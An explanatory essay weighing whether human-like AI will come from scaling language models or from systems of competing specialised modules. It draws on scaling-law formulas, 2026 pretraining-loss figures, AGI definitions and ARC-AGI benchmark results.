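# Human-like machine intelligence: larger models alone or systems of competing specialised modules

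## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human-like machine intelligence means a computer system with mental abilities about as broad as a person's. It is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though people use that term for several different things. Most recent progress towards it has come from large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. When large enough, these models can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about what is still missing. Some think the main need is for much larger models of the present kind. Others think a mind needs several specialised parts whose outputs compete for a small shared channel, as some theories hold that processes in the brain do. The two views may be compatible, since one large model could perhaps run such a competition internally.

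### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and sends the output to other units. The weights and a few other adjustable constants are the network's parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Large language models can have hundreds of billions.

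Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The network gets an example and produces an output, and a procedure called backpropagation traces the error back through the calculation to work out which small change to each parameter would have reduced it. The training program makes all those changes and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the examples are text, cut into tokens (common words, or pieces of rarer ones), and the task is to predict the next token. Developers call this stage pretraining. Later stages include reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. After that, the developers normally freeze the parameters, so conversations with users don't change them.

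Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer keeps a vector for every token in its input. This list of numbers, often several thousand long, holds what the model has computed so far at that position. The vector passes through a stack of dozens or more layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so a vector *x* leaves the layer as *x* + *f*(*x*). Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, layer 50 can still use a result from layer 5.

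Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The weights are all positive and sum to one, so no position is excluded entirely. For a pronoun, much of the weight might go to the noun it refers to. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who helped to develop the method, describes it in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* as "80 percent of this, 20 percent of that". It is easy to confuse this with the attention that psychologists write about, which is more selective and admits one thing while excluding its competitors.

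After the top layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Because each token the model produces becomes part of its input, the model can write out intermediate steps and use them to reach an answer. This intermediate text is its chain of thought. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Surrounding software, often called a harness, carries out the actions the model writes down, such as running code or opening a page, then feeds back the results and continues until the task ends.

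### The two positions and a third possibility

The case for larger models starts from past results. The news site Transformer recounts in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Networks that learn from data have since displaced that approach. The AI researcher Rich Sutton named this pattern the Bitter Lesson: general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to rebuild human thinking by hand.

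The strongest case for relying on larger models alone is that nobody knows how a mind divides up its work, so any division a designer imposes is a guess. A unified model (one network, trained as a whole, that uses the same parameters for every task) leaves the division to training, and specialised parts will form if they help. Scaling (increasing parameters, training data or computation) also keeps improving models, and Transformer found little hard evidence that this will stop soon.

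Defenders of competing modules start from the brain, the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study for long. In global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s, many specialised processes compete to enter a workspace, a channel with limited capacity that broadcasts its content to all of them. Bengio thinks the limit is essential, because a mind that cannot keep track of everything has to find the simple underlying rules. Today's networks have enough parameters to absorb large parts of the internet, yet he thinks they still miss the broader lessons. If he is right, adding parameters will not solve the problem, because a network with spare capacity does not need to find the simple rules.

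Competition between modules might also arise without anyone designing it. Ryota Kanai, Arthur Juliani and Shuntaro Sasai ran experiments on Perceiver, a model that Google DeepMind released in 2021 to combine text, images and audio in one common internal code. According to Scientific American, they found the hallmarks of a workspace in it: independent modules, a process for selecting among them and a working memory. DeepMind had not set out to design one. Because this is a single model and "hallmarks" is a loose standard, the finding shows only that the idea deserves a proper test. But if it held for large models generally, scaling would produce a workspace, and the choice between larger models and competing modules would matter much less.

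### Possible, learnable, cheapest

This debate involves three separate questions: whether a design can do the job given the right parameters, whether training will find those parameters, and whether the design needs fewer resources than the alternatives. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

Attention is an example of how a network can be possible to design but hard to train. A workspace has room for very little, so a network with a true workspace must select one option and drop the rest. Such a network can be designed, but backpropagation cannot train it to choose, because the method follows smooth changes back through the calculation and cannot follow an abrupt one. Bengio and others therefore settled on soft attention, which avoids selecting a single option. In 2021, Bengio's group devised a different training method, the generative flow network, for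 a network that does select one.

*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) compares systems that switch modules fully on or off with systems that run every module and blend the results. Switching takes little computation because only the selected modules run, but it needs special training techniques. Blending is easy to train with the standard method but can take a lot of computation to run. Comparing the two designs on only computation or only ease of training therefore doesn't settle much about which is better.

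Evidence from the brain also needs care. Evolution produced a brain with specialised regions, which shows that such a design is possible and that at least one search process could find it. But that brain had to run on about 20 watts. Salatiello calculates that a brain uses 3.15 megawatt hours over 18 years, while training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used an estimated 1,287, about 400 times as much. A company that can pay for the extra energy may not need a specialised design, however good it is.

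### Three meanings of "human-like"

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to around that time, and perhaps to the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasted this with the caution of outside evaluators. The dispute is partly about test conditions, but it also arises because "human-like" can mean matching what people produce across tasks, learning as efficiently as they do, or being organised like the human mind.

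In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to specify what it means to match human output. They define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They assign 10 points out of 100 to each of ten broad abilities and split each ability into narrower tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), working out what other people know or believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). The definition excludes physical skill and economic value. They set no fixed questions; anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

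| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new things | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

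The total score is less informative than the ten separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall with zero for memory storage and still suffer from a kind of amnesia. Had they multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would have got zero. They also point out that strengths can mask gaps, as when a model rereads a very long input to make up for having no lasting memory of it. For agents, it also matters that the definition does not specify whether doing a task when prompted is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes.

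The scores are also old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and a paper from November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still relied on their published figures. At least one of the scores looks doubtful even for GPT-5. It got 0 for adaptation, a skill illustrated by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted about 83% of cards correctly on a similar test and completed six rules. A different version of the test or a different model setting could explain the gap. Either way, 57 is a rough score from autumn 2025 and doesn't measure the distance left today.

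The nonprofit ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how many actions that takes. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

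Earlier in 2026, the best models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in its best configuration. In a closely related configuration, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the world.

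The test counts the actions a model takes during the game but not the training it had beforehand. Salatiello estimates that an above-average reader would need 5,000 to 50,000 years of continuous reading to get through the training text of a current language model. So Astra learns a new game in about as many actions as a person, after far more training than a person could fit into a lifetime. A defender of scaling can answer that evolution gives people a head start too, and that pretraining is the machine's version of it. There is no agreed way to compare these head starts, and the verdict on learning efficiency depends heavily on how they are counted.

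Of the three meanings, sharing the mind's organisation demands the most of a machine's structure and the least of its performance. The computer scientist Stanley Franklin built a system based on Baars's theory, and Scientific American reports that it missed information whenever its attention moved from one thing to another, which made it as bad at multitasking as people are. That is a fault to fix if the goal is good output, but it counts in the system's favour if the goal is a machine organised like a mind, even if the system is not much use for anything.

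Driving shows how a system can match humans by one of these meanings and fall far short by another. The Transformer article describes a learner who had to log 50 supervised hours behind the wheel, perhaps 1,500 miles, to qualify for a Florida licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. It now drives roughly as a human does, though it occasionally goes in circles for no clear reason, but it has taken around a hundred thousand times as much road practice. The learner had also spent some fifteen years watching things move, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

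People who think larger models alone will be enough mostly mean that the models' output will be human-like, while those who favour specialised modules tend to argue from efficiency or from the brain. Both could be right, because they have different goals.

### What defenders of scaling now claim

Taken literally, "size alone" would mean adding parameters and changing nothing else, which hardly anyone defends. Yann LeCun's statement that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" directly contradicts this literal claim, but it applies less directly to what people at the leading companies believe.

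Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out a wider version to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He calls it the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis and has held it since 2017. Under this hypothesis, the factors that matter are raw computation, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and numerical stability. Parameters matter only as one of the uses of computation. Amodei also argues that reinforcement learning improves with scale in the same pattern as pretraining. The hypothesis is still bold, because it leaves no essential role for a designed division into modules, but it concerns the whole training recipe rather than model size alone.

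Recent results fit the wider version better than the literal one. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories raised its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to its parameters. GPT-6 Astra's best score drops from 99.9% to 62.7% when the harness lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. Much of what looks like a model's ability depends on what it can remember between steps.

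Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, defend a still weaker claim. Adam Khoja helped to write the ten-ability definition, and he and Hiscott examine what it would take to fill each gap in GPT-5's scores. They think ordinary research and engineering would be enough to close the gaps in vision, hearing, speed and working memory and to fix the problem of invented facts. But they think storing new memories needs a breakthrough, about the size of the first reasoning models of 2024 and much smaller than the arrival of pretrained transformers.

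This is a reasonable reading of the gaps, but it partly supports the case for specialised modules. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the missing memory might take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. Designers would be adding this specialised part because scaling had not supplied it. Still, adding one module is far from building a system in which many modules compete for a workspace.

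## What is scaled: parameters, data and computation

Developers can scale a language model by giving it more parameters, training it on more tokens, using more computation in training, or letting it compute for longer when it answers. Researchers write *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens. They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication.

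Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication by the weight and an addition to the sum, and backpropagation takes about four more. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* operations. Generating text takes about 2*N* operations per token, so writing ten times as much text before answering takes about as much computation as using a model with ten times the parameters.

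Parameters and computation are harder to count in practice. In a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the *N* in these formulas is only the number of parameters in use, and the total number can be thirty times higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, points out that a large model can write training text for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the computation counted for the smaller model should include the larger one's.

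Researchers can use formulas fitted to real training runs to estimate how much a model could improve if *N* increased while *D* and the training method stayed the same.

### The fitted formulas

The formulas predict pretraining loss. To measure it, a researcher runs the model on text it has never seen and records the probability it gave to each token, based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A loss of zero would require perfect prediction, which no model can achieve because text isn't fully predictable. Some companies report this loss as log-perplexity.

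Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along smooth curves as parameters, data and computation grow over many orders of magnitude. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. GPT-3, from the same year, fits that advice, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

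This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan's group had reduced the size of the training steps on the same schedule regardless of the length of the run, while Hoffmann's group matched the schedule to the run. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's group built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It did better on nearly every task than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data, and took a similar amount of computation to train.

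Their formula is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *a* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for having seen too little data. Because the penalties are added together, shrinking one does nothing to the other.

For Chinchilla, the parameter penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.937. Ten times the parameters on the same data would cut the parameter penalty to 0.038 and leave the data penalty unchanged, so the loss would fall to 1.891. With unlimited parameters, the parameter penalty would be zero and the loss would be 1.853, the lowest that a model of any size could reach with this much data. That model would assign the correct next token a probability of about 16% on (geometric) average,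 up from about 14% for Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.853 | 1.892 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.859 | 1.931 |

With the 2022 constants, ten times the data helps almost as much as infinitely many parameters, but this comparison is sensitive to the fitted constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a figure in the Hoffmann paper, refitted the formula and got different constants: *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *a* = 0.348, *B* = 2085 and *b* = 0.366. They also found that the margins of error reported by Hoffmann's group were so narrow that justifying them would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

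The refit is more favourable to model size. Chinchilla's data penalty falls from 0.163 to 0.075, so unlimited parameters would remove about half of the reducible loss, up from about a third. Tenfold increases in parameters and in data become nearly equal in value. The refit also matches Chinchilla's design better. Under the 2022 constants, the best use of Chinchilla's training compute would have been a model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, which is not what DeepMind built. The new constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the actual model. Adding parameters still cannot reduce the loss below a floor, and ten times the parameters still lowers it by only 0.045.

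None of the models used in these fits had more than about 16 billion parameters, so the "unlimited" row is a long extrapolation. The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same. A better design or cleaner data changes the constants, and the loss can then fall faster than the formula predicts from increases in *N* and *D*.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

For several years the leading companies kept their loss figures secret. OpenAI published some of its own in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz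 observes that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4 nearly three years later. By November 2026 the figure had fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the method of fitting the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

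The standard formulas predict the opposite shape, a curve that flattens under steady scaling. If a company multiplies its training computation by the same factor every year and divides it sensibly between parameters and data, the part of the loss above *E* shrinks by the same percentage each year. Because that percentage applies to a smaller amount each time, the loss falls by less each year.

So something other than steady growth happened, but it's hard to say how much computation the drop from 0.904 to 0.761 would have required on its own, because the answer is extremely sensitive to *E*, and OpenAI doesn't know its value for its code. Using the exponents from the 2024 refit, which give only a rough estimate because they describe web text, the drop would take under 3 times as much computation if *E* were zero, about 12 times if it were 0.5, and more than 800 times if it were 0.7. An ordinary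 budget increase could cover the smallest of these but not the largest.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in computing, and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation that fits the same facts. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, the acceleration comes from clearing a backlog and need not continue. gw presents this as the default hypothesis rather than as established, which seems right.

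Measurement may explain some of the kink too. Mowshowitz reports worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token isn't comparable when the tokens differ. But that change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a second developer can get a similar result.

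Anthropic's figures show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists the losses: 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. These come from a different dataset than OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the contrast is partly because OpenAI's loss was unusually flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This at least partly supports gw's account of OpenAI.

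Loss also doesn't capture the effects of two things a developer can scale. Reinforcement learning happens after loss is measured, and computation spent on a chain of thought doesn't lower it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but 机器之心 reports that o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o 127 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model, had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137. How much general intelligence a lower loss brings is a separate question, but over those two years OpenAI gained more from reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought computation than from size.

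### How much of the gain comes from method

If better methods change the constants in the formula, we should be able to measure their effect by how much the computation needed to reach the same result falls each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that nearly agree: Epoch AI's finding that the requirement halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess that it falls about fourfold a year, and an academic estimate that it falls about threefold a year.

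Those estimates may be too low for recent years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the threefold figure, because it includes gains from training after pretraining and measures how little computation developers need to match a level already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

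Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR had better evidence than outsiders usually get, including Anthropic's internal test scores and data on how it trains its AI. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic was using more computation, but METR ruled that out as the source of the speed-up and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers cannot check much of it.

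The evidence is fairly strong that recent progress did not come from size alone, but it does not show that methods matter more than scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, using a mixture of experts is equivalent to multiplying the computation by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A company that never built large models would not get the improvement and might not notice that it existed.

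### How large the models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their current models. The most reliable counts are for models with released weights, because anyone can check them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, said in late 2025 that the company's closed models Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, but no technical report supports these figures.

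Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took much less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The statement covers only "most" of the models, and Vladimir Nesov argues in a reply that it is consistent with the largest, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

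Everything past that point is estimated. A run of 10^26 FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with about 900 billion parameters in use, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Developers now usually train on more tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run, so the real number of parameters in use is probably lower. The total number of parameters could still be in the trillions if the model is a mixture of experts. Size can also be guessed from price. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which would fit a model about five times the size, but companies also charge what customers will pay.

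Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the chips' rated speed, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the Claude models of 2026 therefore used less than about five times the training computation of GPT-4, which finished training in 2022.

### Data, chips and power

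Parameters and data should grow together, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about a hundred times the computation to train, which is why much larger models are so expensive.

Data may limit scaling less than it first appears to. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using nearly 3 × 10^28 FLOP, far beyond most of the models of 2026. Much of the text is poor, and filtering shrinks the stock, but developers can reuse what remains. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text.

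The formula also suggests that a developer with 300 trillion tokens of text would have little loss left to remove by any kind of scaling. At that size, the data penalty is only about 0.01 using the 2024 refit, or 0.04 using the 2022 constants. It is unclear whether those last hundredths matter, since OpenAI expects smaller improvements near the loss floor to bring larger gains in ability.

A shortage of chips has limited companies more visibly. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times the training computation of the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, but it used less than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated for the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would have occupied at least 200,000, and probably more, for about three months. The company also needed chips to serve its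 users and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Fivefold growth a year, enough for a new generation every three years, might be feasible.

Memory also limits the number of parameters. A model runs at a reasonable speed only if its weights are in the fast memory of closely connected chips. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill a terabyte. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips holds only 0.64 terabytes, so a model of that size needs several servers and runs more slowly. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips with about 13 terabytes in total. Companies could serve models with several trillion parameters only once they had enough such systems, from late 2025 onwards.

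More computation requires more power, which can be roughly estimated. An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data in the same period would take about 3.2 million chips and 4.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic reduce these figures several-fold, but another tenfold increase in both parameters and data would still multiply the reduced figures by a hundred.

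## The argument that much larger models will be enough

The case for scale has four premises:

1. Pretraining loss will keep falling as models grow.
2. Lower loss brings general abilities, and not only better text prediction.
3. Human-level ability lies at a scale that companies can reach.
4. General methods with more computation overtake whatever structure designers build in by hand.

If the first three claims are true, larger models will eventually match people. If the fourth is also true, nobody will reach that point sooner or more cheaply with a system of designed modules.

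### Why predicting text might produce general ability

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave an early full statement of the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. It could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, though nobody had designed it to do that. Gwern took this as support for the idea that intelligence is just simple units and learning methods applied to varied experience on a very large scale.

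Gwern explains how this could happen using the example of addition. A network can probably store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space a general procedure for adding would need, so memorising comes first in training. But internet text contains far more sums than that. The memorised answers would take up more and more space, while the procedure stays the same size and gets every sum right, so training eventually favours the procedure. The same reasoning applies to learning itself. If the text contains enough kinds of task, training favours one general way of learning tasks over a separate routine for each.

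On this account, a large network contains many rival sub-models, and the better ones win out during training. This differs from competition for a workspace, which would happen each time the model runs.

The explanation works best where examples are plentiful. Where the text has only a handful, memorising them is still easier, and training doesn't push the model towards anything deeper. Gwern also didn't argue for size alone, but described GPT-3's design as old and flawed, expected better ones, and called such models a big part of AGI rather than the whole of it.

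### Falling loss and what comes with it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he compared them to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which no longer holds. He is right that a fitted curve may not hold beyond its data. He also cited GPT-5 as a disappointment, but it used less training computation than GPT-4.5, so it was a poor test of greater scale. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since the talk, but better methods probably account for much of this, so it supports the wider version of the scaling view more than the claim about size.

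Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence, made a different objection in November 2025. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research". He argued that pretraining data is finite, and he didn't believe that a hundred times the scale would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling will keep improving models but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). So he doubts that larger models will become like people.

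Sutskever thinks models lack generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to new situations. He asks Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first. He suspects that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks partly with the published tests in mind. That would explain why a model can score very well on the tests and still, when asked to fix a bug, replace it with another and then bring the first one back.

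The models he was describing are now a year old, and that failure is a poor guide to current ones. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but says simple errors and invented facts are no longer the reason. The broader gap between test scores and performance at work has lasted longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the real tasks a model can finish reliably are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest.

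There is also no formula for turning loss into abilities. Gwern noticed in 2020 that the standard tests missed much of what was new in GPT-3, and asked how anyone could predict what would emerge next. That question is still open, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different scores. Lower loss probably brings broader ability, but nobody knows whether human-level ability arrives at any particular loss.

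Even the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, expects a better design than the transformer. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes a 2026 talk in which Altman said "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to bring as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs, the networks that handled most language tasks before 2017, and would use AI to look for it. Marcus's headline goes further than the quotation, in which Altman doesn't say that AGI depends on a new architecture. He could think that transformers would reach AGI and still want a faster design.

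A change of this sort may already have begun. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped". The term normally means that a model passes its vectors through the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. If the description is right, OpenAI's strongest model of September 2026 differed from GPT-4 in more than size.

### Learning from little experience

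François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, defends its focus on efficient learning by arguing that a developer with enough data can train almost any particular skill into a model. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his complaint that OpenAI set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years.

Chollet's own tests now give that case much less support. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, the best score from OpenAI's standard reasoning model rose from 17.6% to 52.9% between two releases four weeks apart. By September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed scores of 95% and 90% for those two models. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 weakens the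 case further, and leaves Chollet mainly with the objection that models need so much training beforehand.

Sutskever has a good reply to the argument that evolution gave people a head start. Evolution might well have prepared us for seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but it can't have prepared us specifically for mathematics or programming. People also learn these from few examples, so he concludes that they have a better general method of learning.

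The scaling formulas suggest that a larger model can't make up for much of a shortage of data. Suppose a person hears and reads a billion words by adulthood, which is a generous estimate. With a billion tokens, the 2024 version of the formula gives a loss of at least 2.88 for a model of any size. A model with about 43 million parameters, tiny by current standards, could match that if it had unlimited text. The figure is rough, since the formula was fitted mostly to longer training runs and people also learn by looking and acting. But the gap is so large that a different way of learning, or a different kind of experience, seems more likely than size to explain human efficiency.

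Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found the startup AMI Labs, blames both the training task and the reliance on text. A language model has to predict every token, important or not. According to Transformer, his alternative, JEPA, uses a network that compresses its input into an abstract summary and makes predictions in terms of that summary, so it can ignore detail that doesn't matter. A robot running one version learned to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun would combine JEPA with a separate system that learns by acting.

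Language models have since started to control robots too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can do so even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. This weakens the claim that language models can't deal with the physical world, although it is little evidence of whether the model learned efficiently.

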